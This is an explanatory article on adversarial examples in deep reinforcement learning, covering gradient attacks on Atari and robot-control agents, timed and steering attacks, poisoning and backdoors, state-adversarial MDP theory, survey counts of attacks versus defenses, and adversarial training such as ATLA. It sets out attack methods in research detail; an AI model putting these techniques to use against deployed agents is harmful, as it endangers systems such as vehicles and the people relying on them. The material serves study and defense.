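# Why defenses against adversarial examples in reinforcement learning lag behind attacks

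## Adversarial examples when an agent acts step by step

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn it a numerical reward. Researchers have used it to play video games and Go, control robots and steer cars. Most agents today choose their actions with a neural network, which an attacker can fool with an adversarial example. This is an input changed so slightly that a human observer would miss the change, yet it can make the network's output badly wrong. Researchers studied adversarial examples first in image classifiers and then, from about 2017, in agents, where the literature is reputed to contain more and better attacks than defenses. This may be partly because an agent makes hundreds or thousands of decisions in a row, each affecting what it faces next, while a classifier makes one decision per image.

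### Policies, episodes and returns

At each step, an agent receives an observation of the environment's current state and picks an action. The environment then gives the agent a reward and moves to a new state. If the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and the action, the problem is a Markov decision process, or MDP. One run from start to finish is called an episode. In the Atari game Pong, the observation is a stack of recent screen images, the actions move a paddle up or down, and the agent receives a reward when either side wins a point.

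The policy is the rule that turns an observation into an action. It is usually a neural network, and it often gives probabilities, written $\pi(a \mid s)$, rather than a single choice. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return, which Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, a survey of the field, define as the discounted sum of the rewards in an episode:

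$$R(\tau) = \sum_{t} \gamma^t r_t$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 100. The value of a state is the agent's expected return if it starts there and follows its policy. The Q-value of a state and an action is the expected return if the agent takes that action first and follows its policy afterwards.

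### Adversarial examples in image classification

The cheapest recipe for an adversarial example comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They called it the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM. Take an image $x$ with correct label $y$, a network with weights $\theta$, and the loss $J$ that training tries to make small. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image tells the attacker, for each pixel, whether brightening or darkening it would make the network's answer worse. FGSM moves every pixel by the same small amount $\epsilon$ in the harmful direction:

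$$x' = x + \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here, the attacker's perturbation budget $\epsilon$ is the most that any single pixel can change (a limit on the $\ell_\infty$ norm). Limits based on other norms restrict the total change across all pixels and let the attacker concentrate it in a few.

Goodfellow and colleagues explained the method's success by the near-linear behavior of neural networks. A linear unit multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker changes each of $n$ pixels by the budget $\epsilon$ in the right direction, and the weights have average size $m$, the sum shifts by $\epsilon m n$. This shift grows with the number of pixels, even though each pixel changes only slightly. For an 84-by-84 image, 7,056 changes of 0.001 against weights of average size 0.1 shift the sum by about 0.7. Random noise of the same size barely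 shifts the sum because its changes cancel out on average. In Goodfellow and colleagues' experiments, a simple classifier of handwritten digits got 99.9% of the altered images wrong at a budget of 0.25, on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1. That budget is large, although people can still read the digits. A stronger network got 87% of altered small color photographs wrong at a budget of 0.1.

FGSM takes one step and trades strength for speed, a point that Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, stressed when they compared it with slower methods. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many smaller steps of size $\alpha$ and recomputes the gradient each time:

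$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^t + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big)$$

$S$ is the set of allowed perturbations, $L$ is again the loss, and the projection $\Pi$ pulls the image back inside the budget whenever a step leaves it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, restarted PGD from as many as 100,000 random points around an image and found that the runs ended at very similar losses. They took this as evidence that an attacker who relies on gradients will seldom do much better. They also wrote down what a defender should aim for, namely weights that keep the loss low after the attacker has done its worst:

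$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

This formula makes two assumptions that don't hold for an agent: the images come from a fixed distribution $D$, whatever the network outputs, and each image has a correct label $y$.

### The first attacks on Atari agents

Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, describe their experiments as the first to present adversarial examples to a trained agent at test time, although Schott and colleagues credit Behzadan and Munir with an earlier demonstration. Huang and colleagues used an observation attack, which changed the image that reached the policy but not the game itself. They tested it on four Atari games (Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders) and three training algorithms. DQN estimates Q-values and takes the action with the highest,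 while TRPO and A3C learn action probabilities directly. For each game and algorithm, they trained five policies, kept up to three of the best, and averaged the return over ten episodes.

FGSM needs a label, but nobody had labelled the right move for each frame of Pong. The team assumed that the policy already played well and used its preferred action as the label. DQN posed another problem because it always takes the top action, and that rule has a gradient of zero almost everywhere. The team therefore converted DQN's Q-values into probabilities for the attack.

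In many of the combinations, a budget of 0.001 cut the return by half or more. A change that small is about a quarter of one grey level in an ordinary 8-bit image, so it disappears if the image is converted back to that format. At that budget, the attacker therefore has to alter the numbers just before they enter the network. Attacks that concentrated their budget on a few pixels did the most damage. In Pong, one such attack painted a fake ball below the real one.

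The attacker did not need the target's weights either. Huang and colleagues computed perturbations on one policy and applied them to another they had trained for the same game. The perturbations did less damage to the second policy, and less still when the two policies came from different algorithms, but the damage remained substantial in most games. DQN agents were the most vulnerable, though that comparison is somewhat uncertain because a few combinations, such as Seaquest with A3C, had only one policy good enough to test.

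Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*, compared FGSM with random noise on a Pong agent and found FGSM orders of magnitude more effective. As with classifiers, the direction of a perturbation matters far more than its size.

### What changes when decisions come in sequence

The missing label makes defense harder as well as attack. A defender who trains a classifier on adversarial examples can pair each altered image with its true class, but a defender of an agent has only the action the policy would have taken without the attack, which may be a poor one, or an estimate of future reward, which is noisy and changes during training. An attack on a classifier also succeeds if it produces any wrong class, whereas changing an agent's action succeeds only if it reduces reward, and many changed actions do not.

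The agent also has no fixed dataset, because it gathers its own training data by acting. Huang and colleagues point out that even the network's random starting weights therefore affect which states the agent meets. If the defender alters the policy, or attacks it during training, the data change too. In Mądry and colleagues' notation, the data distribution $D$ now depends on the network's weights $\theta$ and the perturbation $\delta$.

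Then there is the matter of consequences. A classifier that errs on one image in a hundred gets one label wrong and the other 99 are unaffected. Suppose instead that an agent has a 1% chance of a wrong action at each step, independently of the other steps. The chance of at least one error in 100 steps is

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63$$

and in 500 steps it is above 99%. Each error moves the environment to a state that the agent would otherwise have avoided, perhaps one it rarely met in training, so in practice the errors may not even stay independent.

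The 63% overstates the chance of disaster, however, because most moves in Pong make no difference while the ball is on the far side of the screen. If only five of the 100 steps are critical, the chance of an error at one of them is about 5%. Random errors are therefore fairly harmless in this kind of game. But an attacker who perturbs only those five steps, and changes the action half the time, has a 97% chance of causing at least one critical error while altering only 5% of the frames.

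Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tested this kind of timing. In an episode of $L$ steps an attacker can choose among $2^L$ sets of frames to alter, far too many to search, so they used a shortcut. At each step they compared the probability the policy gave to its favorite action with the probability it gave to its least favorite:

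$$c(s_t) = \max_a \pi(a \mid s_t) - \min_a \pi(a \mid s_t)$$

A large gap suggests that the choice matters. The attack altered the frame only when the gap passed a threshold, using a method of Carlini and Wagner's to push the agent towards the action it ranked lowest. In one Pong episode, a perturbation at step 84, when the ball was near the edge of the screen, changed the paddle's move from up to down and made the agent lose the point. A perturbation at step 25, when the ball was far away, did not affect the reward.

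Across five games, with DQN and A3C agents and a budget of 0.007 (just under two grey levels), the timed attack brought the return as low as attacking every frame did, while altering about 25% of the frames on average. Kos and Song explored a similar idea on Pong, using the agent's own value estimates to decide when to attack. In both cases, the attacker can get its timing from the agent because a well-trained policy has strong preferences where a mistake would greatly reduce the return, and anyone who can read the network can read those preferences. The agents had no defense, so the 25% figure shows how concentrated the danger is in an ordinary agent but is little evidence about a hardened one.

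Lin and colleagues also tried to steer an agent to a state the attacker chose. They trained a model to predict future frames, searched for a sequence of actions that would lead to the target, and perturbed each frame so that the agent would take the planned action, replanning after each step. In three of the five games, this worked more than 70% of the time for targets up to 40 steps away. It worked less well in Seaquest and Chopper Command, where enemies appear at random and the prediction model was less accurate. This attack has no counterpart in image classification, because a classifier's output for one image doesn't affect which image comes next.

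### The state-adversarial MDP

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen et al., 2020) models this situation as a state-adversarial MDP. This model adds to an ordinary MDP a set $B(s)$, for each state $s$, of the observations the attacker may present there. With images, $B(s)$ is typically every image within the budget $\epsilon$ of the true frame. The attacker is a function $\nu$ that picks an observation $\nu(s)$ from $B(s)$. The agent then chooses action $a$ with probability $\pi(a \mid \nu(s))$, but the reward and next state depend on that action and the true state $s$. For example, a car given a false GPS reading steers based on that reading, but where it ends up depends on its actual position.

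Older models do not quite fit this case. In a partially observable MDP, the agent also cannot see the true state, but observation errors follow fixed probabilities, whereas here they depend on an opponent who knows the policy. In a robust MDP, an opponent can change how the environment behaves, but the agent still observes the true state. Zhang and colleagues make the simplifying assumption that the attacker looks only at the current state and always responds to it in the same way. This describes most attacks published at the time but excludes attackers with a memory.

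From the attacker's side the model turns out to be easy to analyze. Hold the policy fixed. The attacker observes the true state, "acts" by choosing an observation from $B(s)$, and receives the agent's reward with the sign reversed. The chance of reaching the next state $s'$ after showing $\hat{s}$ is just the policy's action probabilities combined with the environment's own:

$$\hat{p}(s' \mid s, \hat{s}) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid \hat{s}) \, p(s' \mid s, a)$$

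That is an ordinary MDP, and everything known about ordinary MDPs applies to it. A best attack exists, and it needs no randomness. For a small problem the attacker can compute the agent's worst-case value $\tilde{V}$ by applying one update over and over until the numbers settle:

$$\tilde{V}(s) \leftarrow \min_{\hat{s} \in B(s)} \sum_a \pi(a \mid \hat{s}) \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s, a)\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma \tilde{V}(s')\big]$$

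For a large problem, the attacker can use reinforcement learning to learn an attack, just as the agent learned its policy. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) trains its adversaries this way. A learned attack is usually weaker than the optimal one, so the return an experiment reports under attack is an upper bound on the agent's worst-case return, and a better attack may lower it further.

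### Why a best policy may not exist

An ordinary MDP has a policy that is best in every state, so a designer never has to give up return in one state to gain it in another. Zhang and colleagues proved that such a policy may not exist when there is an attacker.

A simple example shows why. An agent is in one of two states and stays there. In the first state, "left" earns 1 per step and "right" earns 0. In the second, the rewards are reversed. The attacker can show the agent either state's observation, regardless of which state the agent is in.

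| Policy | Reward per step in the first state, under attack | Reward per step in the second state, under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Trust the observation | 0 | 0 |
| Always left | 1 | 0 |
| Always right | 0 | 1 |
| Toss a coin | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A policy that trusts the observation earns 1 without an attacker and 0 with one, because the attacker swaps the two observations. Under attack, "always left" still earns 1 in the first state, and "always right" earns 1 in the second, but no policy earns 1 in both. Let $p$ be the probability of "left" after the first observation and $q$ the probability of "left" after the second. In the first state the attacker shows whichever observation makes "left" less likely, so the agent earns $\min(p, q)$. In the second state the attacker shows the one that makes "left" more likely, so the agent earns $1 - \max(p, q)$. These rewards add up to $1 - |p - q|$, which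 is never more than 1, while a policy that was best in both states would need a total of 2.

Zhang and colleagues' counterexample has three states, two actions and a discount factor of 0.99. The policy that is optimal without an attacker has a value of 100 in every state, which falls to 0 in every state under attack. Choosing between the two actions by coin toss has a value of 50 in every state, with or without an attacker. Always taking the first action has a value of 100 in two of the states and 0 in the third. The example also shows that randomness can help a defender, unlike in an ordinary MDP, where some deterministic policy is always optimal. Under attack, none of the eight deterministic policies does at least as well as the coin toss in every state.

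Both examples let the attacker pass off any state as any other, which is a much larger change than a quarter of a grey level. The conflict arises only where the attacker can confuse states that call for different actions. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025) excludes such cases by definition, using a version of the model in which the attacker may present only observations that have the same optimal action as the true state. The conflict then disappears, because the ordinary optimal policy acts correctly under every permitted attack. Getting a neural network to learn that policy, including on inputs it did not see in training, is still a problem. Even in the unrestricted model, Zhang and colleagues could bound the lost return, with a bound that depends on how far the action probabilities move within $B(s)$.

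Classifiers face this conflict too. If two images with different labels are so close that the attacker can turn both into the same picture, no classifier can label both correctly. But the distribution $D$ fixes how much each image counts, so the designer can resolve the conflict by minimizing the average loss. In a sequential task, how often each state comes up depends on the policy and the attacker, so there are no fixed weights for computing an average.

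Zhang and colleagues left open whether an agent that remembers past observations could escape the result. Kaplowitz, Bohnet Zurcher and colleagues (2026), in *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs*, returned to the three-state example and proved that even with memory, no policy is best from every starting state. The intuition comes from the two-state case, where the attacker can show the same observation forever in both states. The agent in the paper's model never learns its reward while it acts, so nothing in its memory distinguishes the two states.

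They also show that the difficulty goes away once the designer knows the probabilities of the starting states, which play roughly the same role for the agent as $D$ does for the classifier. An equilibrium then exists, meaning a pair of strategies that neither side can improve on by changing only its own, and the agent's strategy in it earns the most that any policy can guarantee. If the two-state agent starts in the first state 80% of the time, "always left" earns 0.8 per step on average, and no policy can guarantee more.

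Memory can help either the agent or the attacker. Kaplowitz and colleagues built a two-step game in which giving both players memory lowered the agent's value from 0.25 to 0. In the Atari game Freeway, memory helped the agent. Its value was 0.857 without an attacker. With an attacker, it was 0.817 when both sides had memory and about 0.759 when neither did. The team had to modify Freeway for an observation attack to have any effect, because a fixed sequence of moves was optimal from the usual start regardless of what the screen displayed. They hid which of two similar positions the game began in and let the attacker blur the difference.

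Finding such an equilibrium is much harder than finding the best attack on a fixed policy. The Freeway calculation, with a look-ahead of 12 decisions, took about two seconds, but only because the team could merge the many game states that behaved identically. On randomly generated games, every two extra steps of look-ahead multiplied the solving time by 20 to 30, and a game ten steps deep, with 3.1 million states, took more than half an hour.

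## How many attacks and defenses have been published, and the reasons given for the gap

Surveys list attack papers and defense papers in separate tables, so readers can compare the counts. *The Faults in Our π\*s* (Behzadan and Munir, 2018) reviewed the literature a year after the first attacks on Atari agents. *Challenges and Countermeasures for Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ilahi, Usama and colleagues, 2020) listed nearly four times as many papers. *Security of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Demontis, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) paid special attention to self-driving cars, and a later extended version covered 86 studies.

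A fair comparison of the three surveys requires the same counting rule for all of them. A paper counts once per table, however many attacks or defenses it contains, so a paper in both the attack and defense tables counts once in each.

| Survey | Attack papers | Defense papers | Papers in both tables | Distinct papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behzadan and Munir | 9 | 8 | 2 | 15 |
| Ilahi and colleagues | 28 | 34 | 6 | 56 |
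| Demontis and colleagues | 46 | 36 | 4 | 78 |

The 2018 survey lists one more attack paper than defense papers, and the survey by Demontis and colleagues lists ten more, while the survey by Ilahi and colleagues lists six more defense papers than attack papers. Even in the survey by Demontis and colleagues, there are fewer than 1.3 attack papers for each defense paper. The rows cannot be added together because the surveys overlap. For example, all three count Kos and Song's Pong paper as both an attack and a defense. None of the surveys is complete, and Behzadan and Munir warned that papers in the field appear so fast that they might have missed notable recent ones.

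### What moves the count

Robust control accounts for much of the high number of defenses in the survey by Ilahi and colleagues. It trains an agent to cope with disturbances, such as a push or a change in friction, whether or not an attacker causes them. Pinto and colleagues, for example, trained simulated robots against a second agent that applied forces to destabilize them. Judging by the survey's descriptions, eight of the 34 defense papers belong to this group. Four more deal with false or noisy rewards, and two with attacks that alter the agent's chosen action. Another paper tests collision-avoidance systems, and one marks a policy so that its owner can recognize a copy, but neither of these protects the agent's behavior.

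That leaves 18 defense papers about altered observations or states. Ilahi and colleagues also recorded what each attack targets, and 21 of their 28 attack papers target the state. The full survey has six more defense papers than attack papers, but with the same restriction on both sides, it has three more attack papers. The difference is small, and it is doubtful whether some of the 18 papers should count as defenses. For instance, Rusu and colleagues found a way to copy a large network's policy into a smaller one. The survey counts this as a defense partly because a smaller network has fewer parameters to attack.

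The same restriction removes two of Behzadan and Munir's eight defenses, both based on game theory. In one, players learn from corrupted payoffs, and in the other, a controller trains against a disturbance. All nine attack papers remain, so the count becomes nine attacks to six defenses.

Poisoning accounts for more of the gap in the largest survey, by Demontis and colleagues. A poisoning attack interferes with an agent's training, for example by changing its rewards, whereas the attacks on Pong described earlier fooled an agent that had finished learning. Of the survey's 46 attack papers, 16 are about poisoning, and 10 of its 36 defense papers address only attacks or disturbances during training. Excluding both groups leaves 30 attack papers and 26 defense papers, which reduces the gap from 10 papers to 4.

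Counting rows instead of papers in Demontis and colleagues' tables also widens the gap between attacks and defenses, from ten to 17. They describe their attack table as an overview of 50 attacks, but it has 54 rows from 46 papers, because seven papers fill more than one row. Xiao and colleagues' paper fills three, with attacks on observations, actions and the environment. The defense table has 37 rows from 36 papers.

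A paper that proposes both an attack and a defense adds one to each total, so leaving it out changes the ratio of attacks to defenses but not the difference between them. Such papers distort the count only when a survey lists them as just an attack or just a defense. For example, Pattanaik and colleagues devised a stronger gradient attack and then retrained agents on it. The two earlier surveys each include their paper in both the attack and defense tables, but Demontis and colleagues include it only in their defense table.

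None of the tables shows whether a later attack has beaten a defense, so defenses that no longer protect an agent are still counted. Attacks do not go out of date in the same way, since one that worked on an undefended Pong agent in 2017 still works on that agent today. Behzadan and Munir noted in 2018 that the main defenses for image classifiers had already proved weak against adaptive attacks, which an attacker designs with full knowledge of the defense. A count of only the defenses that still work would be lower, but the surveys do not contain the information needed to make one.

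### Fewer defenses, weaker defenses, and defenses for fewer settings

People who say that defenses lag may mean that there are fewer of them, that they work less well, or that they cover fewer situations. The evidence differs for each claim.

Attacks outnumber defenses in two of the three surveys, by margins that depend on what counts as a defense. These counts are also a poor measure of quality, since ten defenses that each stop one attack may be less useful than one that stops all ten.

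The argument that defenses are weak comes mainly from Ilahi and colleagues, who concluded that most defenses work only against the kind of attack they were designed for and offer no guarantee against others. Some are only partly effective even against that kind. When Lee and colleagues retrained an agent on their own attack against its actions, the attack's success rate fell only by half. Kumar and colleagues trained a network to filter out false rewards, but once the chance of a false reward passed 50%, the agent began to learn from the false ones.

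Many of the published attacks have limits too. Demontis and colleagues point out that researchers have tested most attacks on driving agents only in simulators, without the sensor noise, changing weather and delays of a real road. Only a minority of the attacks work in what they consider a realistic black-box setting, where the attacker sees a system's inputs and outputs but not its workings. Attacks can also be too slow. Tekgul and colleagues argue that the state may change before an attacker finishes computing a perturbation for it, so they use perturbations computed in advance that work in many states.

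Some attacks also do limited damage. Han and colleagues attacked an agent that was learning to protect a computer network by flipping the sign of up to 5% of the rewards at each training step. Behzadan and Munir report that this slowed the agent's learning, but that it still learned the best actions given enough time. Researchers would have to test attacks and defenses against each other under the same conditions to show that defenses are weaker, because the number of papers on each doesn't measure how well they work.

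The shortage is clearest in particular settings. Sorting the papers in Demontis and colleagues by setting gives much more lopsided counts than the overall 46 to 36:

| Setting | Attack papers | Defense papers |
|---|---|---|
| Tested on a driving task | 13 | 2 |
| Several learning agents in one environment | 11 | 5 |
| Backdoor planted during training | 5 | 1 |
| Copying an agent's policy | 1 | 0 |

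Of the two defenses tested on driving, one was tested on a simplified straight road and the other at an intersection with several vehicles, but neither on a real car. The 11 multi-agent attack papers include Kos and Song's, but their Pong agent played alone, so ten may be the better count. None of the multi-agent defenses was designed to scale efficiently to large groups of agents, such as a fleet of vehicles.

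A backdoor makes an agent behave normally until it meets a trigger, such as a stop sign with a yellow sticker. Ilahi and colleagues report that Kiourti and colleagues planted one by changing only 0.025% of the training data. The only defense in the table comes from Wang and colleagues, who had designed a backdoor attack for settings with several agents but tested their defense on single agents. Demontis and colleagues report that further training on clean data has not been enough to remove backdoors.

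The zero for copied policies is less certain. The survey by Ilahi and colleagues includes a watermark, developed by Behzadan and Hsu, that is meant to defend against copying. They trained an agent to respond uniquely to a particular sequence of states, with little effect on its normal performance. An owner can then test whether a suspected copy responds the same way. This can expose a copy but does not prevent copying.

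Ilahi and colleagues also found very few defenses, across these settings, for agents whose observations are not images. This is hard to reconcile with their own table, in which at least eight of the 18 defenses against altered observations or states were tested on tasks such as CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, or Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. Observations in these tasks are normally short lists of numbers, such as positions and speeds. Ilahi and colleagues may have meant applications outside the standard test problems, where their table does have few entries. They found a similar shortage of attacks. One exception they described was an attack by Wang and colleagues on an agent that managed an electric vehicle's energy. Small changes to the agent's inputs made it waste fuel or drain the battery before the end of the trip.

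### Reasons given for the gap

The surveys say more about why defense is difficult than about why there are fewer defense papers. Most of the following explanations come from their discussions of open problems, and using them to explain the number of papers is an inference that the survey authors seldom make.

A common argument is that an attacker needs to succeed only once, while a defender has to stop every attack. In the state-adversarial MDP, an attack researcher needs to find only one attacker $\nu$ that lowers the return, but a full defense has to work for every $\nu$ within the budget. Ilahi and colleagues come closest to making this argument. They cite Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' observation that an attacker can generate new adversarial examples that fool a classifier, however many a defender has already added to its training data. They also doubt detectors, because new attacks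 appear so often that nobody can be sure a detector will recognize the next one.

An agent also gives the attacker more places to interfere than a classifier does. According to Behzadan and Munir, the attacker can rearrange the environment, tamper with the sensors, change the reward signal, corrupt the stored experience from which the agent learns, or take over the motors that carry out its actions. Protecting a self-driving car's camera does not help if the attacker moves obstacles on the road, or if the car uses GPS to measure its progress during training and the attacker sends false coordinates.

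Behzadan and Munir, as well as Ilahi and colleagues, point out that attacks on agents can be hard to tell from normal behavior. The main way to detect poisoning in classifiers has been to look for a shift in the training data, but an agent's training data shift anyway as it learns. Many agents still choose some actions at random after training, so an unusual action doesn't prove an attack. The evidence may also disappear quickly. Clark and colleagues sent a robot down the wrong route by tampering with its sensor readings, and it returned to the correct route as soon as they stopped.

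Another explanation is that defending an agent takes more work than attacking it. A test-time attacker looks for weak points in a finished agent, while most defenders have to retrain the agent. Demontis and colleagues classify 26 of the 36 defense papers as proposing methods that build in robustness during training. They discuss the burden of retraining as an obstacle to using defenses in cars, though, and do not offer it as a reason for the number of papers. They prefer such methods to detectors and filters, which add time to every decision when a car may have very little to spare. Ilahi and colleagues see the same difficulty with combining several defenses, as researchers have done for classifiers, because the extra computation could delay an agent that has to act in real time.

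Training against an adversary may also fail to converge, because when the agent and its opponent learn together, every improvement by one changes the problem for the other. Behzadan and Munir, citing Pattanaik and colleagues, write that an equilibrium between the two is usually hard to find. Demontis and colleagues list stability and resource use among the unsolved problems in training all parts of a driving system against an adversary. The results can also depend on the learning algorithm. Ilahi and colleagues report that a game-based method by Abdullah and colleagues made agents noticeably more robust with TRPO and PPO but brought no significant improvement with DDPG, even on the simple task of balancing a pendulum.

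An agent that trains against one opponent may also learn to beat only that opponent. Vinitsky and colleagues expected this to happen with most existing methods, so they trained their agent against a population of adversaries drawn at random.

Theory lagged behind the attacks. In 2018 Behzadan and Munir complained that no one had properly explained the causes of any of the vulnerabilities in their survey, perhaps because researchers did not understand the learning algorithms well enough. Zhang and colleagues introduced the state-adversarial MDP in 2020, three years after the first attacks, and said that earlier defenses lacked a sound theoretical basis. Ilahi and colleagues repeat this criticism. Attackers can manage without such a theory for longer, because a large drop in the score is enough to show that an attack works.

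All three surveys mention the lack of shared benchmarks. Behzadan and Munir found that papers on the same problem used different measures, which made their results hard to compare. Some reported the smallest perturbation that succeeded, others the number of training steps an attack took, and others the share of adversarial examples that also fooled a second agent. Behzadan and Hsu later proposed two general measures: the largest loss of return an attacker can cause, and the fewest perturbations needed to cause it. Ilahi and colleagues welcomed these as a start but considered them inadequate. Demontis and colleagues want tests of driving agents to measure collisions, traffic violations, and the delay that a defense adds.

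Demontis and colleagues suggest that expense may be why nobody had tested a defense on a real car. A test vehicle costs well over $20,000, more than most research laboratories can afford. But they give the same reason for the lack of real-world tests of attacks, so it does not explain why there are more papers on attacks than on defenses.

Publication incentives may also contribute to the gap. A dramatic failure may be easier to publish than a modest improvement in robustness, and a single successful attack may be enough for a paper. None of the three surveys contains evidence for this explanation. Testing it would require knowing how many attack and defense papers researchers submit and how many journals and conferences accept.

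### Attacks that nobody had tried on agents

Attack research on agents has a backlog of its own. Demontis and colleagues found that researchers had tried only some of the known attacks on classifiers against agents, partly because the differences between the two make the attacks hard to transfer. They give these dates for the first attack of each kind:

| Type of attack | First on classifiers | First on agents |
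|---|---|---|
| Altered input after training | 2004–2005 | 2017 |
| Poisoning that ruins what the system learns | 2012 | 2017 |
| Poisoning that affects only chosen inputs or states | 2017 | 2018 |
| Backdoor with a trigger | 2017 | 2020 |
| Copying the model | 2016 | 2021 |

The delay ranges from one year to more than a decade. The earliest attacks on classifiers got spam past e-mail filters, years before neural networks dominated image recognition. The first row therefore exaggerates how long researchers had a method they could easily apply to an agent.

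Other attacks on classifiers had not been adapted to agents. Demontis and colleagues found no demonstration of an attack that slows an agent down, even though a delay could be dangerous in a moving car. They also call for studies of membership inference, in which an attacker works out whether particular data were used in training, and of model inversion, which could expose sensitive driving data. According to the survey, every existing defense for agents likewise adapts a technique that researchers first developed for classifiers.

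## Adversarial training, from attacked frames to learned opponents

One way to defend an agent is adversarial training, which means attacking it during training so that it learns from the attacked inputs. Mądry and colleagues did this with classifiers. The first versions for agents borrowed gradient attacks from the work on images, and later ones train a second agent to attack the first.

### Retraining on attacked frames

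Kos and Song retrained their Pong agent on frames altered with FGSM or random noise. A DQN agent stores the attacked frames in its replay buffer, a store of past experience that it learns from. Behzadan and Munir trained DQN agents this way in 2017 and varied how often they attacked. Their agents recovered when the attack altered 20% or 40% of observations during training, but not when it altered 80% or 100%.

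Classifiers can learn even when every training image is attacked, because each image keeps its correct label. An agent has to learn from rewards instead, and if almost every observation is false, it may rarely reach the states that give rewards.

Pattanaik and colleagues aimed their gradient attack at the network that estimates the agent's future return. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* tested agents retrained under this attack on four simulated robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator that most later work on this defense also uses. The robots earn reward mainly by moving forward. The one-legged Hopper observes 11 numbers, Walker2d and HalfCheetah observe 17, and the four-legged Ant observes 111. The paper compared the retrained agents with an ordinary agent trained with PPO, a standard algorithm that improves a policy in small steps.

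Under the most damaging of six kinds of attack, retraining lowered Hopper's return from 636 to 291 and Walker2d's from 1,086 to 733. It raised HalfCheetah's from −660 to 447 and Ant's slightly, from −872 to −672, but a return that far below zero means that the Ant was walking backwards. Retraining also lowered clean return on all four tasks, by 39% for Ant.

The team blamed the weak attacks used in training, which gave the agents no practice against strong ones. Zhang and colleagues had also found in 2020 that this kind of retraining could not reliably make an agent robust. For Atari games, the team suspected instead that the network misreads the screen, and thought penalizing its sensitivity directly would work better than retraining.

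### Training the attacker as well

If weak attacks are the problem, the obvious remedy is to train against a strong one. Against a fixed policy, the attacker faces an ordinary MDP, so it can learn its attack by reinforcement learning. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* turned this into a defense called alternating training with learned adversaries, or ATLA. The agent and the adversary are both neural networks, and they take turns:

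1. Freeze the agent. At each step the adversary sees the true state and proposes a change to every number in the observation, which the program clips to the budget. The agent acts on the result, and the adversary receives the agent's reward with the sign reversed.
2. Update the adversary with PPO on this batch of experience.
3. Freeze the adversary and let the agent collect a new batch while the adversary distorts what it observes.
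4. Update the agent with PPO, then return to the first step.

A simulator could also give the agent the true state during training, but agents trained this way did worse. Ideally, each side would train until it stopped improving before the other took its turn. In the experiments, each side made only one update per turn. This takes much less computation, but the agent trains against an adversary that is still learning and may be much weaker than the worst case.

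The team also gave some agents a memory. When a fixed adversary distorts the observations, the agent faces a partially observable MDP, where the best policy generally depends on past observations. In a small grid world with a target and several traps, the agent's policy was a lookup table, so there was no neural network to fool. Yet an adversary that could shift the agent's apparent position by one square repeatedly made it step into a trap. A standard solver for partially observable problems then found a policy with eight memory states that earned almost the full reward against the same adversary.

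Such solvers can't handle problems as large as the simulated robots. The team therefore used an LSTM, a network that carries information forward from one step to the next. The table gives clean return, then the lowest return under any of the six kinds of attack:

| Task | PPO | PPO with memory | ATLA | ATLA with memory | ATLA with memory and a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,167 / 636 | 3,060 / 784 | 2,559 / 976 | 3,487 / 1,224 | 3,291 / 1,772 |
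| Walker2d | 4,472 / 1,086 | 2,785 / 1,259 | 3,138 / 2,213 | 3,920 / 3,219 | 3,842 / 3,239 |
| Ant | 5,687 / −872 | 5,696 / −513 | 4,894 / 33 | 5,612 / 716 | 5,359 / 3,765 |
| HalfCheetah | 7,117 / −660 | 5,609 / −886 | 5,417 / 2,170 | 5,766 / 2,485 | 6,157 / 4,806 |

Memory helped little without an adversary in training, and on HalfCheetah the agent with memory did worse under attack. Combining memory with ATLA raised both clean and attacked return on every task. The tests were fairly demanding, since the team ran hundreds of adversaries against each agent. For each method, the team trained 21 agents and reported the one with median robustness. Returns still varied a lot across episodes, and the average attacked return of 2,170 on HalfCheetah has a standard deviation of 2,097.

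In Ant, the hardest case, ATLA with memory kept only 716 of its 5,612 points under attack, perhaps because an adversary that has to choose 111 changes at every step learns slowly and so gives the agent poor practice. Adding the penalty in the last column, which discourages the policy from changing its action when the observation changes slightly, raised the score under attack to 3,765. Training with the penalty but no adversary gave 2,511.

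Sun and colleagues later narrowed the adversary's task to picking a bad action for the agent. A gradient attack then searches for the perturbation that produces that action. ATLA with this kind of adversary is called PA-ATLA.

### The cost of two learners

*Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues, 2025) compared how much experience these methods need. Ordinary PPO was trained for 5 million steps on HalfCheetah and 10 million on Ant, while ATLA was trained for 10 million and 20 million. ATLA needs about twice as many steps because the agent and the adversary each collect their own experience.

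Some algorithms, such as soft actor-critic (SAC), need far less experience than PPO because they reuse old data. SAC learned HalfCheetah in a million steps. But when the agent and the adversary are both learning, their records go out of date, unlike a classifier's fixed training images. The adversary's record of a past step includes how the agent reacted to a false observation, and the agent may react differently once it has learned something new. The agent's own records go out of date in the same way when the adversary changes.

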